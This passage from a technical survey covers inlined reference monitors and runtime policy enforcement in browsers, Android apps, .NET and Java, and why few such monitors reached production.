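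ConScript was much faster than the earlier methods. In small tests, a function with advice took on average 1.24 times as long as normal, compared with 3.42 times for a function with a JavaScript wrapper. ConScript caused no statistically significant slowdown on Google Maps, MSN or Gmail, while an earlier rewriting system had reported overheads of 30 to 73 per cent. But the policy in the site tests blocked only functions that the sites didn't call, so those results mainly reflect the time to install the advice.

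Live Desktop, a Microsoft file-sharing application, was a better test of the overhead of running checks, because opening a folder involved about 40 calls to methods in the protected classes. The average slowdown was 0.9 per cent, within the measurement error.

### What each location gained and lost

| Location | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy (BrowserShield) | one update protects a whole company, with no new software on its computers | slow; must parse pages exactly as the browser does; can't read encrypted traffic |
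| Page (self-protecting JavaScript) | no translation; a site can deploy it alone | must find every alias; shares built-in functions with the attacker |
| Engine (ConScript) | covers every alias and all new scripts; fast | each browser maker has to adopt and maintain it |

ConScript added only 969 lines to the JavaScript engine. But a website can't rely on a feature that its visitors' browsers lack, and only browser makers can add it for everyone.

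A powerful policy language inside the browser can also help attackers. An attacker's page could load a bank's site in a frame and attach a policy that copies the bank's cookies whenever the site reads them. WebJail, which Van Acker and Sabelfeld describe, used similar hooks but avoided policies written in JavaScript for this reason. Its policies can only allow a category of functions, forbid it, or restrict it to listed values, which prevents the attack but also excludes most rules that depend on earlier events.

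Other researchers still rewrote scripts but tried to insert fewer checks. In *Efficient Runtime Enforcement Techniques for Policy Weaving*, Joiner, Reps and colleagues first analyse a script to find where it might break the policy, then add run-time checks only there, much as Clara did for Java. They report that this is workable for real JavaScript programs.

### What browsers adopted

Browser makers chose narrower mechanisms. With *Content Security Policy*, a site lists the addresses its pages may load scripts from, and a strict policy also blocks `eval` and scripts written directly into the HTML. *Trusted Types*, which Chrome introduced in 2020 and other browsers later supported, makes a page pass strings through functions chosen by the site before they can become HTML or code. It resembles ConScript's `aroundScript` hook but covers only a fixed set of entry points.

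A *sandboxed frame* puts untrusted content in a separate page that has reduced rights and can communicate with the main page only through messages. AdJail, a research system from 2010, similarly ran an advertisement in a hidden frame and copied permitted changes to the visible page. According to Van Acker and Sabelfeld, this raised the average loading time from 489 to 652 milliseconds.

Together, these mechanisms cover several of ConScript's policies, but not those that need memory:

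| ConScript policy | Closest browser mechanism |
|---|---|
| Load scripts only from listed addresses | Content Security Policy |
| Pass no strings to `setTimeout` to run as code | Content Security Policy |
| Hide cookies from scripts | a setting on each cookie |
| Open at most three pop-up windows | a sandboxed frame can forbid pop-ups but can't count them |
| Create no links to other sites after reading a cookie | none |

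*WebPol* (2017) objects more broadly that the browser's built-in mechanisms only control whether a script can access data, while a site often needs to let a script use private data without sending it elsewhere. That restriction is an information-flow rule, which an ordinary execution monitor can't enforce exactly either.

Confinement within the language is still used mainly on platforms that control which code loads first. Secure ECMAScript (SES) is a restricted form of JavaScript in which code can affect only the objects it receives. Its `lockdown` function freezes the built-in objects before untrusted code runs, which prevents the redefinitions that defeated earlier wrappers. wal.sh's *JavaScript Security* illustrates the principle with a small test from October 2026, in which an attempt to add a method to every function failed after three built-in objects were frozen.

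As of 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses SES to confine plug-ins from other developers. Salesforce, whose business software runs components from many suppliers on one page, gives each supplier's code a separate JavaScript environment with modified built-in functions. Both companies can require developers to write code that works under these restrictions.

JSand, a research system built on SES, had to rewrite old scripts in the browser to support them. Van Acker and Sabelfeld report that this raised an application's average loading time by 365 per cent. JSand's designers expected an increase of 203 per cent even for scripts that needed no rewriting.

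## Android: rewriting apps to narrow their permissions

In 2012, a user installing an Android app saw a list of the permissions it requested and had to grant all of them or not install it. The permissions were also broad, so a shopping app that needed only its own company's servers had to request access to the whole Internet. The user could not revoke that access later without uninstalling the app.

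Researchers could design a better permission system for Android but had no way to get it onto people's phones. *Aurasium* (Xu, Saïdi and Anderson, 2012) points out that phone models ran many different versions of Android and that ordinary users would not compile and install a replacement. Google, the phone makers and the cellular companies also had conflicting incentives. Several groups therefore changed the apps instead. Their tools unpack an app, add a monitor and repackage it so that it installs on an ordinary phone.

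Narrower permissions are practical only if apps need little of the access they request. In *Dr. Android and Mr. Hide* (2012), Jeon, Micinski and colleagues searched the code of 750 popular apps for web addresses and found a median of eight domains per app. A short list of domains could replace unlimited internet access for more than half of the apps.

### Where each system intercepts a request

Most Android apps consisted of bytecode for Dalvik, the virtual machine that Android used at the time. To reach the network, this bytecode calls a method in Android's Java library. The method calls native libraries, which call the C library, which makes the system call. The rewriting tools intercepted requests at different points along this path:

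- Aurasium intercepts calls from Android's native libraries to the C library.
- I-ARM-Droid, by Davis, Sanders and colleagues, in *I-ARM-Droid*, changes the call instructions in the app's bytecode. Davis and Chen (2013), in *RetroSkeleton*, extended the method.
- AppGuard, by Backes, Gerling and colleagues (2013), in *AppGuard*, leaves the app's calls alone. When the app starts, it replaces the library methods that they lead to.
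- Dr. Android redirects calls to Mr. Hide, a set of services that run outside the app and hold the permissions in its place.

Changing call instructions is difficult because a call doesn't always name the method that will run. Suppose a policy covers `bind`, a method of Android's `DatagramSocket` class, and a developer's class `DevSocket` inherits that method. A call to `DevSocket.bind` runs Android's code, but a search for `DatagramSocket.bind` would miss it. I-ARM-Droid and RetroSkeleton solve this by inserting a "wedge" class between the two classes, so that `DevSocket` inherits a version of `bind` that contains the check.

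Reflection hides the method's name altogether. I-ARM-Droid's prototype blocks reflection. RetroSkeleton instead replaces each call to the reflection library with code that finds out at run time which method the app is calling, and runs the usual check if the policy covers that method.

### One network connection in Aurasium and AppGuard

Backes and colleagues tested AppGuard on the app of wetter.com, a German weather site. The app needs to contact the site's own servers, but it also fetches advertisements from elsewhere. Under Aurasium, a request for an advertisement would go through these steps:

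1. The app calls any of Android's networking classes. All of them lead to the same native library.
2. The native library looks up the address of the C library's `connect` function in a table. Aurasium overwrote this entry when the app started, so the call goes to Aurasium's own function.
3. That function reads the server's numerical address and passes it to the policy, which compares it with a list of malicious addresses and can ask the user what to do.
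4. If the policy allows the connection, Aurasium calls the real `connect`.

AppGuard intercepts the same request much earlier:

1. When the app starts, AppGuard finds Dalvik's record for the method `URL.openConnection`. It saves the pointer to the method's instructions and puts a pointer to its own code in its place.
2. The app calls `openConnection`, and Dalvik runs AppGuard's code, which receives the full web address as a Java object.
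3. AppGuard runs the check for each policy that covers this method.
4. If none of them objects, AppGuard uses the saved pointer to run the original method.

A simplified check for the weather app looks like this:

```
void checkConnection (URL url) throws IOException {
   if (!url.getHost().equals ("wetter.com"))
      throw new IOException ();
}
```

An app normally gets an `IOException` when a connection fails, so a well-written app can keep running. The test used a pattern that also accepts the site's subdomains, and the weather app kept working but showed no advertisements.

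Aurasium's position saves the policy author from listing every networking method, because they all eventually call `connect`. But it makes other requests hard to interpret, because an app asks for contacts, text messages or the user's location by sending a block of bytes to another process, always through the same C function, `ioctl`. Aurasium has to reconstruct the request from those bytes, and a new version of Android could change their format. Xu and colleagues found the format largely stable across the three versions they tested.

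AppGuard receives ordinary Java objects, so its policies are easier to write and can return substitute values. But the policy author has to find every relevant method, as with Naccio's platform interface. To block Internet access, AppGuard covers `openConnection`, the constructors of several socket classes, and other functions.

### Moving the permission out of the app

Aurasium, I-ARM-Droid, RetroSkeleton and AppGuard all leave the app's original permissions in place, so an app that gets around the monitor regains everything it asked for. Dr. Android removes the permission itself. To let an app read names from the address book but not phone numbers, it works as follows:

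1. Dr. Android deletes the contacts permission from the app's list and adds a narrower one that Mr. Hide defines.
2. It changes the app's bytecode so that queries for contacts go to Mr. Hide.
3. Mr. Hide, which has the real permission, checks which fields the app may read. It queries the address book and returns only those fields.

If the app tries to query the address book directly, Android blocks the query because the app no longer has permission. This applies even to native code, which the other tools could not fully control.

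Davis and colleagues rejected this design for I-ARM-Droid because interprocess calls are slow and open files or database connections are hard to pass between processes. They also objected that the monitor would need the permissions of every app it served, so a bug in it could give an app access that it had never requested. Jeon and colleagues reduced this last risk in Mr. Hide by splitting the work among separate services, each with a single Android permission. The design was still complex to implement. They had to rebuild large parts of Java's networking libraries, and they did not support WebView, the component that displays web pages inside an app.

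### The policies tested

I-ARM-Droid's tests only logged calls, but the other systems enforced policies on real apps. Aurasium asked the user before an app read the phone's identifying numbers or sent a text message. It intercepted an attempt by the malicious app FakePlayer to text a premium-rate number.

Jeon and colleagues implemented five narrower permissions, including one that lets an app see the phone's location only to within about 150 metres. In 14 apps, they found 35 uses of the broad permissions and could replace 31 of them. The other four included a file manager's Internet access, which had to stay unrestricted because the app connects to any server the user names.

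RetroSkeleton's four policies covered more than security. One asked the user about network requests, and another switched connections to encrypted versions where possible. The other two displayed a count of background requests and translated the app's text.

Backes and colleagues wrote nine policies for AppGuard. One stopped an old version of the Twitter app from uploading the user's address book. Another limited the number of paid calls and messages from an app. They mention that AppGuard could also block an app's Internet access after it reads contacts (the read-then-send rule), but they don't report testing this.

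AppGuard's policy language extends SPoX with a way to keep values secret. A messaging app such as WhatsApp needs to find out which of the user's contacts have accounts. Under the example policy, AppGuard keeps the phone numbers and gives the app placeholders. The app can request a hash of a number to send to its server. But phone numbers are short enough for a server to hash every possible one and look for matches, so the policy protects them less than it seems to. The tool for translating such policies into Java was still unfinished.

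### How many apps still ran

| System | Apps rewritten | Apps that ran afterwards | Added size | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurasium | 4,734 of 4,751 | all 3,189 tested | 52 KB | 6 to 35% on requests to system services |
| I-ARM-Droid | 30 of 30 | all 30 | about 13 KB before compression | 0.11 microseconds per call |
| RetroSkeleton | 97.6 to 100% of 1,119, depending on the policy | 93.2 to 99.6% of those rewritten | 7 to 11 KB | as for I-ARM-Droid |
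| AppGuard | 25,482 of 25,482 | 99.3% of those stable before | 3.7 KB, plus a monitor loaded at startup | up to 14% on three operations |
| Dr. Android and Mr. Hide | 14 of 14 | all 14, some without web content | not reported | 10 to 50% on four operations |

The time overheads for Aurasium and AppGuard are calculated here from the running times in their papers, because some of the printed percentages don't match those times. For instance, Xu and colleagues report an overhead of 14 per cent for contact queries, but an increase from 1,270 to 1,340 milliseconds is less than 6 per cent. AppGuard's calls were timed with its policies switched off, so its figures include the time taken to intercept a call but not the time taken to decide whether to allow it.

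Mr. Hide was slowest on contacts, where 100 queries took 0.95 seconds instead of 0.63. That adds about three milliseconds to each query, which a user is unlikely to notice.

Each study used a different standard for whether a rewritten app ran. Xu and colleagues counted an app as started once Aurasium had intercepted its first call, which doesn't establish that the app worked. Backes and colleagues sent each app 1,000 random taps and other events and checked that it didn't crash. Davis and Chen launched each app in an emulator and examined a screenshot and the logs. Only Jeon and colleagues tried to use every feature they could reach and compared the results with the original app's. They did this for 14 apps, chosen partly because their tools could handle them.

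These tests are therefore good evidence that rewriting rarely crashes an app, but weaker evidence of transparency. RetroSkeleton's encryption policy did worst because it intercepted many constructors, the methods that create objects. Its replacement code sometimes left a second reference to an object that was never set up, and Android refused to run the app. Davis and Chen knew how to fix this but hadn't done so. Most of AppGuard's failures came from apps that didn't handle the error they received when AppGuard blocked a call.

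### How completely rewriting controlled an app

A rewritten app that runs normally may still be able to avoid the checks. In 2013 Hao, Singh and Du examined this systematically in *On the Effectiveness of API-Level Access Control Using Bytecode Rewriting in Android*. They found that some attacks bypass the checks on library calls, while others make those checks difficult to implement. They aimed the attacks at incomplete rewriters and gave advice on building better ones.

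The AppGuard paper describes a gap of the first kind. A malicious app can contain its own copy of part of Android's library and call the layer beneath it, bypassing the method AppGuard replaced. An app can also get another program to act for it. For example, it can send private data off the phone without making a network call itself, by asking the browser to open a web address that contains the data. AppGuard can block such requests, but only if the policy's author has thought of them.

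Inherited methods and reflection are examples of the second kind. A rewriter can handle both, as RetroSkeleton does, but each needs special handling, and a tool without it leaves calls unchecked.

### Signatures, updates and the law

Every Android app carries its developer's digital signature, and any change to the package invalidates that signature. The rewriter doesn't have the developer's private key, so it must sign the new version with its own key.

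Android lets apps with the same signature share data. Aurasium and AppGuard preserve this by assigning each developer a substitute key and signing all of that developer's apps with it. A rewriting service that stores these keys has to guard them closely, since a thief could use them to sign malicious updates that phones would accept.

Android also accepts an update only if its signature matches the installed version's. A rewritten app has a different signature, so it stops receiving updates from the app store, including security fixes. Xu and colleagues considered this a minor problem because they expected people to use Aurasium mostly on standalone apps from untrusted sources. It matters more for apps like Twitter's. AppGuard checks for new versions itself and offers to download and rewrite them.

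Installation is awkward too. An AppGuard user had to remove the original app, install the rewritten one and turn on a setting that allowed apps from outside Google's store. On phones of that time, this setting also made it easier to install a harmful app by mistake.

Some apps check their own signature and refuse to run if it has changed. Developers do this to stop criminals from distributing altered copies, but a malicious app can use the same check to push the user back to the unmonitored version. AppGuard can intercept the check and return the original signature. Both its designers and Aurasium's expected a determined developer to eventually find a way to detect the change anyway.

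Davis and Chen also note that whether it is legal to take an app apart, change it and redistribute it depends on the country and the app's licence. They expected some developers to object, since a policy that blocks advertisements removes income. A developer could refuse to supply any store that rewrote apps. If a rewritten app misbehaved, its user might not know whether to blame the developer or the rewriter.

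### Hooks in the platform

*Android Security Framework* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2014) returned to changing Android itself, but without committing it to any one security policy. It added general-purpose hooks to Android's system services and used existing hooks in the kernel. Researchers could then write a policy as a separate module, as Linux already allowed for its kernel.

The framework can also load a monitor into an app's memory as the app starts. The monitor still runs inside the app, but the package is unchanged, so its signature remains valid and the app can update normally.

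To test this, the researchers converted AppGuard into a module. They moved its decisions and stored settings out of the app and into Android's *middleware*, the layer of system services between apps and the kernel. This took 728 lines of changes, and adapting the monitor inside the app took another 46, in a module of 5,059 lines. The module enforced AppGuard's original policies in the same way.

Such a small change suggests that AppGuard's policies depended little on repackaging. But the framework needed a modified version of Android 4.3, which most users could not install, so it would help them only if Google or the phone makers adopted it. AppGuard depended on the layout of Dalvik's internal records, and that part of it would have needed rewriting after Android 5.0 replaced Dalvik in 2014.

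Google also narrowed permissions in Android itself. Starting with Android 6.0 in 2015, apps built for the new version had to request sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or the camera, while running. Users could refuse a permission and keep the app, or withdraw the permission later. In 2021, Android 12 added an option to share only an approximate location, nine years after Mr. Hide had offered something similar.

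These changes made the simplest uses of AppGuard unnecessary. However, Android 6.0 still granted Internet access automatically, so a user could not restrict the weather app to its own servers. Its permissions also could not express the read-then-send rule.

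## What the inserted checks did not see

An inlined monitor enforces its policy only if a check runs before every security-relevant event and tests an up-to-date state. This can fail in four ways:

- The program decides at run time which method a call reaches, so the rewriter may not recognise the call.
- The program performs the action in machine code, where a bytecode rewriter has placed no checks.
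- Two threads run the same check before either has recorded its action.
- The action has an effect that the policy should prevent, but it matches no event on the policy's list.

### Calls whose target is unknown

Reflection and class loading let a program run methods that appear nowhere in the code the rewriter processed. *Virtual calls*, the ordinary way to call a method in Java and .NET, cause a milder form of the problem. The instruction names a method, but the type of the object at run time determines which version of it runs. JavaScript programs can hide a function's name too, and ConScript dealt with that inside the browser's engine. Rewriters had three defences:

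| Defence | Examples | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the feature | SASI's Java prototype and Mobile exclude reflection | programs that need the feature cannot run |
| Wrap it | Naccio supplies a rewritten class when a program loads one by name | every route needs its own wrapper |
| Check at run time | RetroSkeleton finds out which method each reflective call will reach | harmless calls become slower too |

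Polymer avoids much of the difficulty by putting its hook inside the body of each listed method. Every call to the method then runs the hook, whether direct, virtual or reflective. But this requires changing the library, which a phone may keep in read-only memory. The hook also runs when the library calls its own methods, so it is hard to forbid file access while allowing a logging routine that writes to a file.

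Vanoverberghe and Piessens (2008), in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, put the checks in the application instead, around each call to a listed method. They developed this *caller-side rewriting* for the S3MS project's .NET monitor. It leaves the library unchanged and checks only the calls that the application makes itself, so a policy can allow the logging routine. But the rewriter has to find every call that might reach a listed method.

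### One virtual call in .NET

Suppose the library has a class `Channel` with a method `Send`, and a subclass `SmsChannel` whose own version of `Send` sends a text message. The policy restricts `SmsChannel.Send`. The application contains these lines:

```
Channel c = new SmsChannel ();
c.Send ("hello");
```

The compiled call names `Channel.Send`, but `c` holds an `SmsChannel`, so the virtual machine runs `SmsChannel.Send`. A rewriter that searched only for the restricted name would miss the call.

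Vanoverberghe and Piessens therefore require the list of monitored methods to be *upward closed*: if a method is on the list, so is every method it overrides. `Channel.Send` joins the list even though the policy doesn't restrict it. The rewriter then replaces the call with a block of code that does the following:

1. It stores the object and the text in new local variables that no other code changes.
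2. It passes them to a *dispatcher*, a routine that tests the object's actual type. Here the type is `SmsChannel`, so the dispatcher runs the policy's check for `SmsChannel.Send`. For a plain `Channel`, it would run a check that always succeeds.
3. If the check raises no error, the block reloads the stored values and makes the original call.
4. When `Send` returns, the block runs the policy's code for a completed call. If `Send` fails, it runs the policy's code for errors and passes the error on to the application.

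The rewriter also adjusts the jumps in the surrounding code, so that none of them can land inside the block and skip the check.

The application might also define its own class, `MyChannel`, that inherits `Send` from `SmsChannel`. A call to `MyChannel.Send` would run the library's code under a name that no policy author could have listed. Vanoverberghe and Piessens forbid this inheritance and require the application to define its own `Send`. That method can call the library's version, and the rewriter finds the inner call. A tool could add the method automatically, much as I-ARM-Droid later added wedge classes to Android apps.

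.NET also has *delegates*, objects that hold a set of methods and call them all on request. When an application tries to put a listed method into a delegate, the rewriter substitutes a small wrapper method that makes the same call with checks around it.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens proved that, in a simplified model of .NET, the policy's code runs around every call to a listed method and at no other time. They also proved transparency, meaning that inserting checks that do nothing leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. To their knowledge, theirs was the first provably correct inliner for a bytecode language with both virtual methods and delegates. Aktug, Dam and Gurov had earlier studied inlining formally for ConSpec monitors on the Java virtual machine, in *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring*.

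The .NET proof omits threads, and also interfaces, which are another way to call a method without naming the class that supplies it. It also assumes that the library never gives the application a delegate that already contains a listed method. This was true for the methods that had been monitored so far, but a new version of the library could change it.

### Machine code called from Java

Java's type rules don't apply to the native machine code that a Java program calls, so this code can act without triggering a check and can even overwrite the monitor's variables. When Java code deletes a file, the library first calls the Security Manager. *CHERI JNI* (Chisnall, Davis and colleagues, 2017) points out that native code can bypass this check by calling the operating system directly to delete the file.

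An attacker who exploits a bug in a native image decoder gains the same power, even if the developer meant no harm. Chisnall and colleagues cite a study that found 59 security flaws in the native code of Java 1.6, any one of which could let an attacker bypass Java's protections.

The simplest defence is to forbid applications from including native code, but Chisnall and colleagues cite a survey in which 86 per cent of the 50 most popular Android apps included some. A ban also can't cover the around one million lines of C in Java's own library.

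A monitor can instead wrap native methods and check each call to them, as Naccio does for library methods. This works only if the wrapper's author knows everything the method does. That is reasonable to expect for a documented library method, but not for machine code from an unknown developer.

The remaining defence is to isolate native code, so that it can't reach the monitor's memory. Chisnall and colleagues compare several ways to do this:

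| Method | Added time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process (Sun Labs) | over 800% in some cases | has to copy data between processes |
| Software fault isolation (Robusta) | 3 to 5% at best, 1,647% at worst | keeps all native code in one sandbox |
| Memory protection in hardware (CHERI) | negligible compared with ordinary native calls | needs a new kind of processor |

Robusta confines native code with the technique from which SASI grew. *Bringing Java's Wild Native World under Control* describes two versions, one inside the Java virtual machine and one, named Arabica, outside it. In both, all native methods share a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over one method can reach the data of all the others. Robusta's overhead was highest for functions that execute only a few instructions, because entering and leaving the sandbox takes far longer than the work itself.

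In CHERI, every pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach, and the processor checks them at each access. A Java program can therefore give a native method access to only a single array, and can use a new sandbox for every call. Chisnall and colleagues found that the interface adds little time, but they tested it on a prototype processor with a slow Java interpreter, so their result does not show how fast a full system would be.

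Isolation protects the monitor but doesn't report what the native code does. If native code can still send a message from its sandbox, a security automaton for the read-then-send rule needs to receive that event too. Robusta connects native system calls to the Java Security Manager. An inlined monitor would need a similar connection, and someone would have to map system calls to the policy's events.

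### Two threads and one message

Suppose a policy allows one message per run, and the rewriter inserts this check before each send:

```
if (sent >= 1)
   halt ();
sent = sent + 1;
```

With two threads, the program can send two messages:

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | `sent` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tests `sent` and passes | | 0 |
| 2 | | tests `sent` and passes | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1 | | 1 |
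| 4 | | adds 1 | 2 |
| 5 | sends its message | | 2 |
| 6 | | sends its message | 2 |

The usual fix is a *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread has to hold the lock while it tests and updates `sent`, thread 2 can't run its test until thread 1 has updated `sent`. The monitor can then release the lock before the message goes out, as PoET does.

That is not enough if a policy counts messages after sending them. Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010), in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs*, print a ConSpec contract of this kind for the S3MS chess game. It tests the count in a `BEFORE` clause and raises it in an `AFTER` clause. (The contract is meant to allow 100 text messages but allows 101, because it permits a send whenever the count is at most 100 and the count starts at 0.)

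With the limit reduced to one, such a policy forbids a send that begins after another has finished. It allows two sends that overlap, because neither has finished when the other begins. An inlined monitor can't enforce exactly this rule:

- If it releases the lock during the send, thread 1's send can finish just before thread 2 runs its test. Thread 1's inserted code hasn't updated the count yet, so thread 2 passes and sends a forbidden message. The monitor is not secure.
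- If it holds the lock until the count is up to date, thread 2 has to wait and then fails the test. The program can no longer make the overlapping sends that the policy allows, so the monitor is not transparent.

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014), in *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, proved that this dilemma between security and transparency is unavoidable unless the policy is *race-free*, meaning that its verdict doesn't depend on the order in which concurrent actions occur. For race-free policies, they built an inliner that is both secure and transparent. A policy author can often make a policy race-free by having it count each message before the message is sent.

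Holding the lock throughout the call can also freeze a correct program. If a monitored method makes each thread wait until another thread has called it too, the first thread takes the lock and waits inside the method, while the second waits for the lock. A slow network request would hold up every other monitored call.

Locks can also remove behaviour by preventing reordering. When threads share variables without coordinating, Java lets compilers and processors reorder some reads and writes. In an example from the 2010 paper, one thread sets a variable `beforeA`, makes a monitored call and then sets `afterA`. Another thread makes an extra call only if it finds `afterA` set and `beforeA` still unset, which reordering makes possible. Locks around the monitored calls prevent this reordering, so the extra call never happens, even if the policy allows it.

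Dam and colleagues concluded that transparency is a meaningful requirement only for programs whose threads coordinate properly. For other programs they proposed *strong conservativity*, which requires the monitor to stop a program only when it is about to break the policy. They proved that their 2010 inliner, which holds the lock throughout each call, meets this requirement if the monitored methods never wait for other threads and the virtual machine never raises an internal error.

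Java's specification allows such an error to occur at any moment, even during a check. The inliner then ends the program. This avoids the wrong counts that Cheko's tests exposed in SPoX's rewriter, but it can stop a program that has obeyed the policy.

The 2010 inliner enforced policies on four S3MS applications and added 951 nanoseconds to each monitored call on a Sony Ericsson phone. The timing test called an empty method in a loop, so this figure doesn't include the time that threads would lose waiting for each other.

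### Effects that match no listed event

Even a perfect rewriter adds checks only for the events on its list. Polymer's uncircumventability theorem assumes that this list is complete, and the SPoX and AppGuard policies showed that a complete list is hard to write. A program may also get another program to act for it, as researchers found on Android.

Java's own developers had similar trouble. Srivastava, Bond and colleagues report in *A Security Policy Oracle* that after 15 years of development, Java's standard libraries still had missing and misplaced permission checks. Some of these mistakes let untrusted programs run native code or change private variables. They looked for these mistakes by comparing several implementations of the same library, since a check that appears in only one suggests an error in another. Evans had proposed comparing two Naccio platform interfaces for the same reason.

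A complete list can also go out of date. Suppose a policy restricts `send`, and a new version of the library adds `sendAll`, which sends several messages at once. Whether the old policy still works depends on where the checks are and how the new method works:

| How `sendAll` works | Check inside `send` | Check around the application's calls to `send` |
|---|---|---|
| it calls `send` for each message | runs | does not run |
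| it calls native code directly | does not run | does not run |

Caller-side policies therefore need more frequent revision. A rewriter could avoid silent gaps by rejecting calls to unreviewed library methods, but then a harmless addition to the library could break a program.

Some effects, such as leaks of private data, have no suitable event for a monitor to check at any level. The thesis *Inlined Reference Monitors Certification, Concurrency and Tree Based Monitoring* combines inlining with *taint tracking*, which marks data and follows the marks as the program copies the data.

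The table compares how some of the main systems handled these gaps. Each proof applies to a formal model, and none covers a method that the policy's author left off the list.

| System | Event level | Gaps excluded by proof | Gaps excluded by assumption or ban | Gaps left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASI on x86 | machine instructions | none | self-modifying code | writes through a misplaced stack pointer |
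| SASI on Java | bytecode instructions | none | reflection, class loading | actions inside native code |
| Naccio | resource operations | none | errors in the platform interface | memory and processor use |
| PoET | method calls | none | tampering, through Java's type safety | races under policies that are not race-free |
| Polymer | calls to listed methods | ways around the policy | incomplete lists | a few methods that the virtual machine treats specially |
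| Vanoverberghe and Piessens | the application's calls to the library | virtual calls, delegates it creates | delegates the library supplies | interfaces and threads, which the proof omits |
| *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* | method calls and returns | missing or faulty checks | threads, reflection | actions a library method performs for the program |
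| Dam and colleagues (2010) | the application's calls to the library | races on the monitor's state | reflection, monitored methods that wait | inherited methods |
| AppGuard | library methods | none | changes to Dalvik's internal records | native code, private copies of the library |

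## Why few inlined monitors reached production

Between 1999 and 2014, researchers showed repeatedly that inlined monitors could enforce useful policies on real programs, but their policy languages rarely spread beyond the groups that designed them. Four explanations are plausible:

- The checks slowed programs down too much.
- Correct policies took too much effort to write.
- The monitors missed too many actions.
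- Nobody had both a motive to deploy a monitor and the power to do so.

### Speed and coverage

If speed were the main obstacle, the fastest systems should have spread furthest. The table includes Native Client, a part of Google's Chrome browser that ran machine code from websites. Its figures come from Tan (2012), in *Binary-Level Software Security*.

| System | Measured slowdown | Who had to deploy it | Wide use |
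|---|---|---|---|
| SASI on x86 | 36 to 264% on three programs | whoever compiled the program | no |
| Naccio | 70% on tar, about 2% or less on two other programs | each user | no |
| Java Security Manager | 250% on tar | Sun, later Oracle | in every Java release until 2025, but normally off |
| SPoX | almost none on 13 of 14 programs | each user | no |
| BrowserShield | 1.7 seconds per page | a company, at its firewall | no |
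| ConScript | none measurable on three large sites | browser makers | no |
| Native Client, 32-bit x86 | 5% | Google | in Chrome |
| Native Client, 64-bit x86 and ARM | 20% | Google | in Chrome |

Only the two tar figures come from the same test, so the other rows allow only a rough comparison. Overhead is a reasonable explanation for why BrowserShield and SASI on x86 didn't spread, but it doesn't explain the results for the group as a whole. SPoX and ConScript added almost no overhead to most programs and remained research systems, while Google shipped Native Client with 20 per cent overhead.

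Gaps in coverage don't explain why some monitors reached production and others didn't, either. Java's libraries still had missing permission checks after 15 years of use. Google held a public contest to attack the program that verified Native Client code, and according to Tan the contestants found bugs. Both products stayed in use because their owners could repair them. Gaps may still have put off some careful buyers, but the researchers didn't study buyers, so there is no direct evidence either way.

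### One policy for every program

The inserted checks that did reach wide use enforce a fixed policy, so nobody has to write one. Native Client, a direct descendant of software fault isolation, is an example. Developers compiled their programs with a modified version of gcc that added the checks. As in the original technique, a verifier examined each program before it ran.

Wahbe and colleagues had protected their checks by reserving registers, but 32-bit x86 processors have too few to spare. McCamant and Morrisett solved this by dividing the code into 16-byte blocks and keeping each check in the same block as the instruction it guards. Before a computed jump, an added instruction clears the last four bits of the destination, so the jump can land only at the start of a block and not between a check and the guarded instruction. Native Client used the same idea.

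They also reduced the check on a write to one instruction. Suppose a module's data occupies addresses 0x20000000 to 0x2000FFFF. The added instruction combines each address with 0x2000FFFF, keeping only the bits that are set in both:

| Address the module tries to use | Address after the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x20001234 | 0x20001234 | the write goes ahead unchanged |
| 0x7FFE1234 | 0x20001234 | the write lands in the module's own data |
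| 0x12341234 | 0x00001234 | the processor stops the module, because nothing occupies that memory |

The fixed policy also made verification easier. Tan, Morrisett and others wrote RockSalt as a replacement for Google's verifier. It had 80 lines of C and some tables, compared with 600 lines in Google's, and it checked a large program in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.9. The proof assistant Coq checked most of the proof that RockSalt was correct.

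In 2017 Google announced that it would drop Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that all the major browsers had begun to support. With WebAssembly, the browser itself translates the website's code into machine code and adds the protection. Each module has its own block of memory. The browser either compares each address with the block's limits or surrounds the block with unusable memory, so that a stray access causes a processor fault. Since 2021, Mozilla has also used WebAssembly for the original purpose of software fault isolation, by confining some of Firefox's own libraries, such as its spell-checker.

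The other success is *control-flow integrity*, which Abadi, Budiu, Erlingsson and Ligatti described in 2005. Erlingsson had co-designed SASI, and Ligatti had co-designed Polymer. The technique defends against attackers who exploit a memory bug to overwrite a stored address and make the program jump to code of their choice. A tool works out where each jump may legitimately go and puts an identifying number at each permitted destination. It then inserts code before each computed jump to check that the destination has the right number.

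In Tan's example, `sort` receives a pointer to a comparison function, either `lt` (less than) or `gt` (greater than). Both functions carry the same number. If an attacker replaces the pointer with the address of a function that starts other programs, the number doesn't match and the check halts the program.

The simple version doesn't track earlier calls, so if two routines both call `bar`, it lets `bar` return to either one, regardless of which made the current call. The technique also allows any attack that follows the program's normal paths, such as changing the name of the file the program is about to open.

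Microsoft added a coarse form of control-flow integrity to its C++ compiler around 2015, and the open-source compiler Clang added a more precise form in 2015. Google began using Clang's version for the Android kernel in 2018. Both compilers insert checks on calls made through pointers but rely on other defences to protect function returns.

A policy that restricts memory writes and jumps is easier to adopt than a policy language. A correct program never writes outside its own memory or jumps to an unlisted address, so the same rule suits almost every program and nobody has to decide what each program may do. The compiler recalculates the permitted jumps each time a developer builds the program, whereas a list of methods that can send email becomes outdated unless a person revises it. The events to monitor are also easy to list, because a processor has a fixed set of instructions that write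 or jump.

The developer only has to turn on a compiler option and the user does nothing, but the policy covers much less. Neither technique can express the read-then-send rule, because a program can read a private file and send it away without misusing memory.

### The end of the Java Security Manager

The Java Security Manager is the best available test of whether the effort of writing policies limits the adoption of monitors. Developers wrote its checks into the library by hand, so it wasn't an inlined monitor in the strict sense. Unlike the research systems, it came with every copy of Java, and professional developers maintained it for over 25 years. Even so, few users supplied the policy it required.

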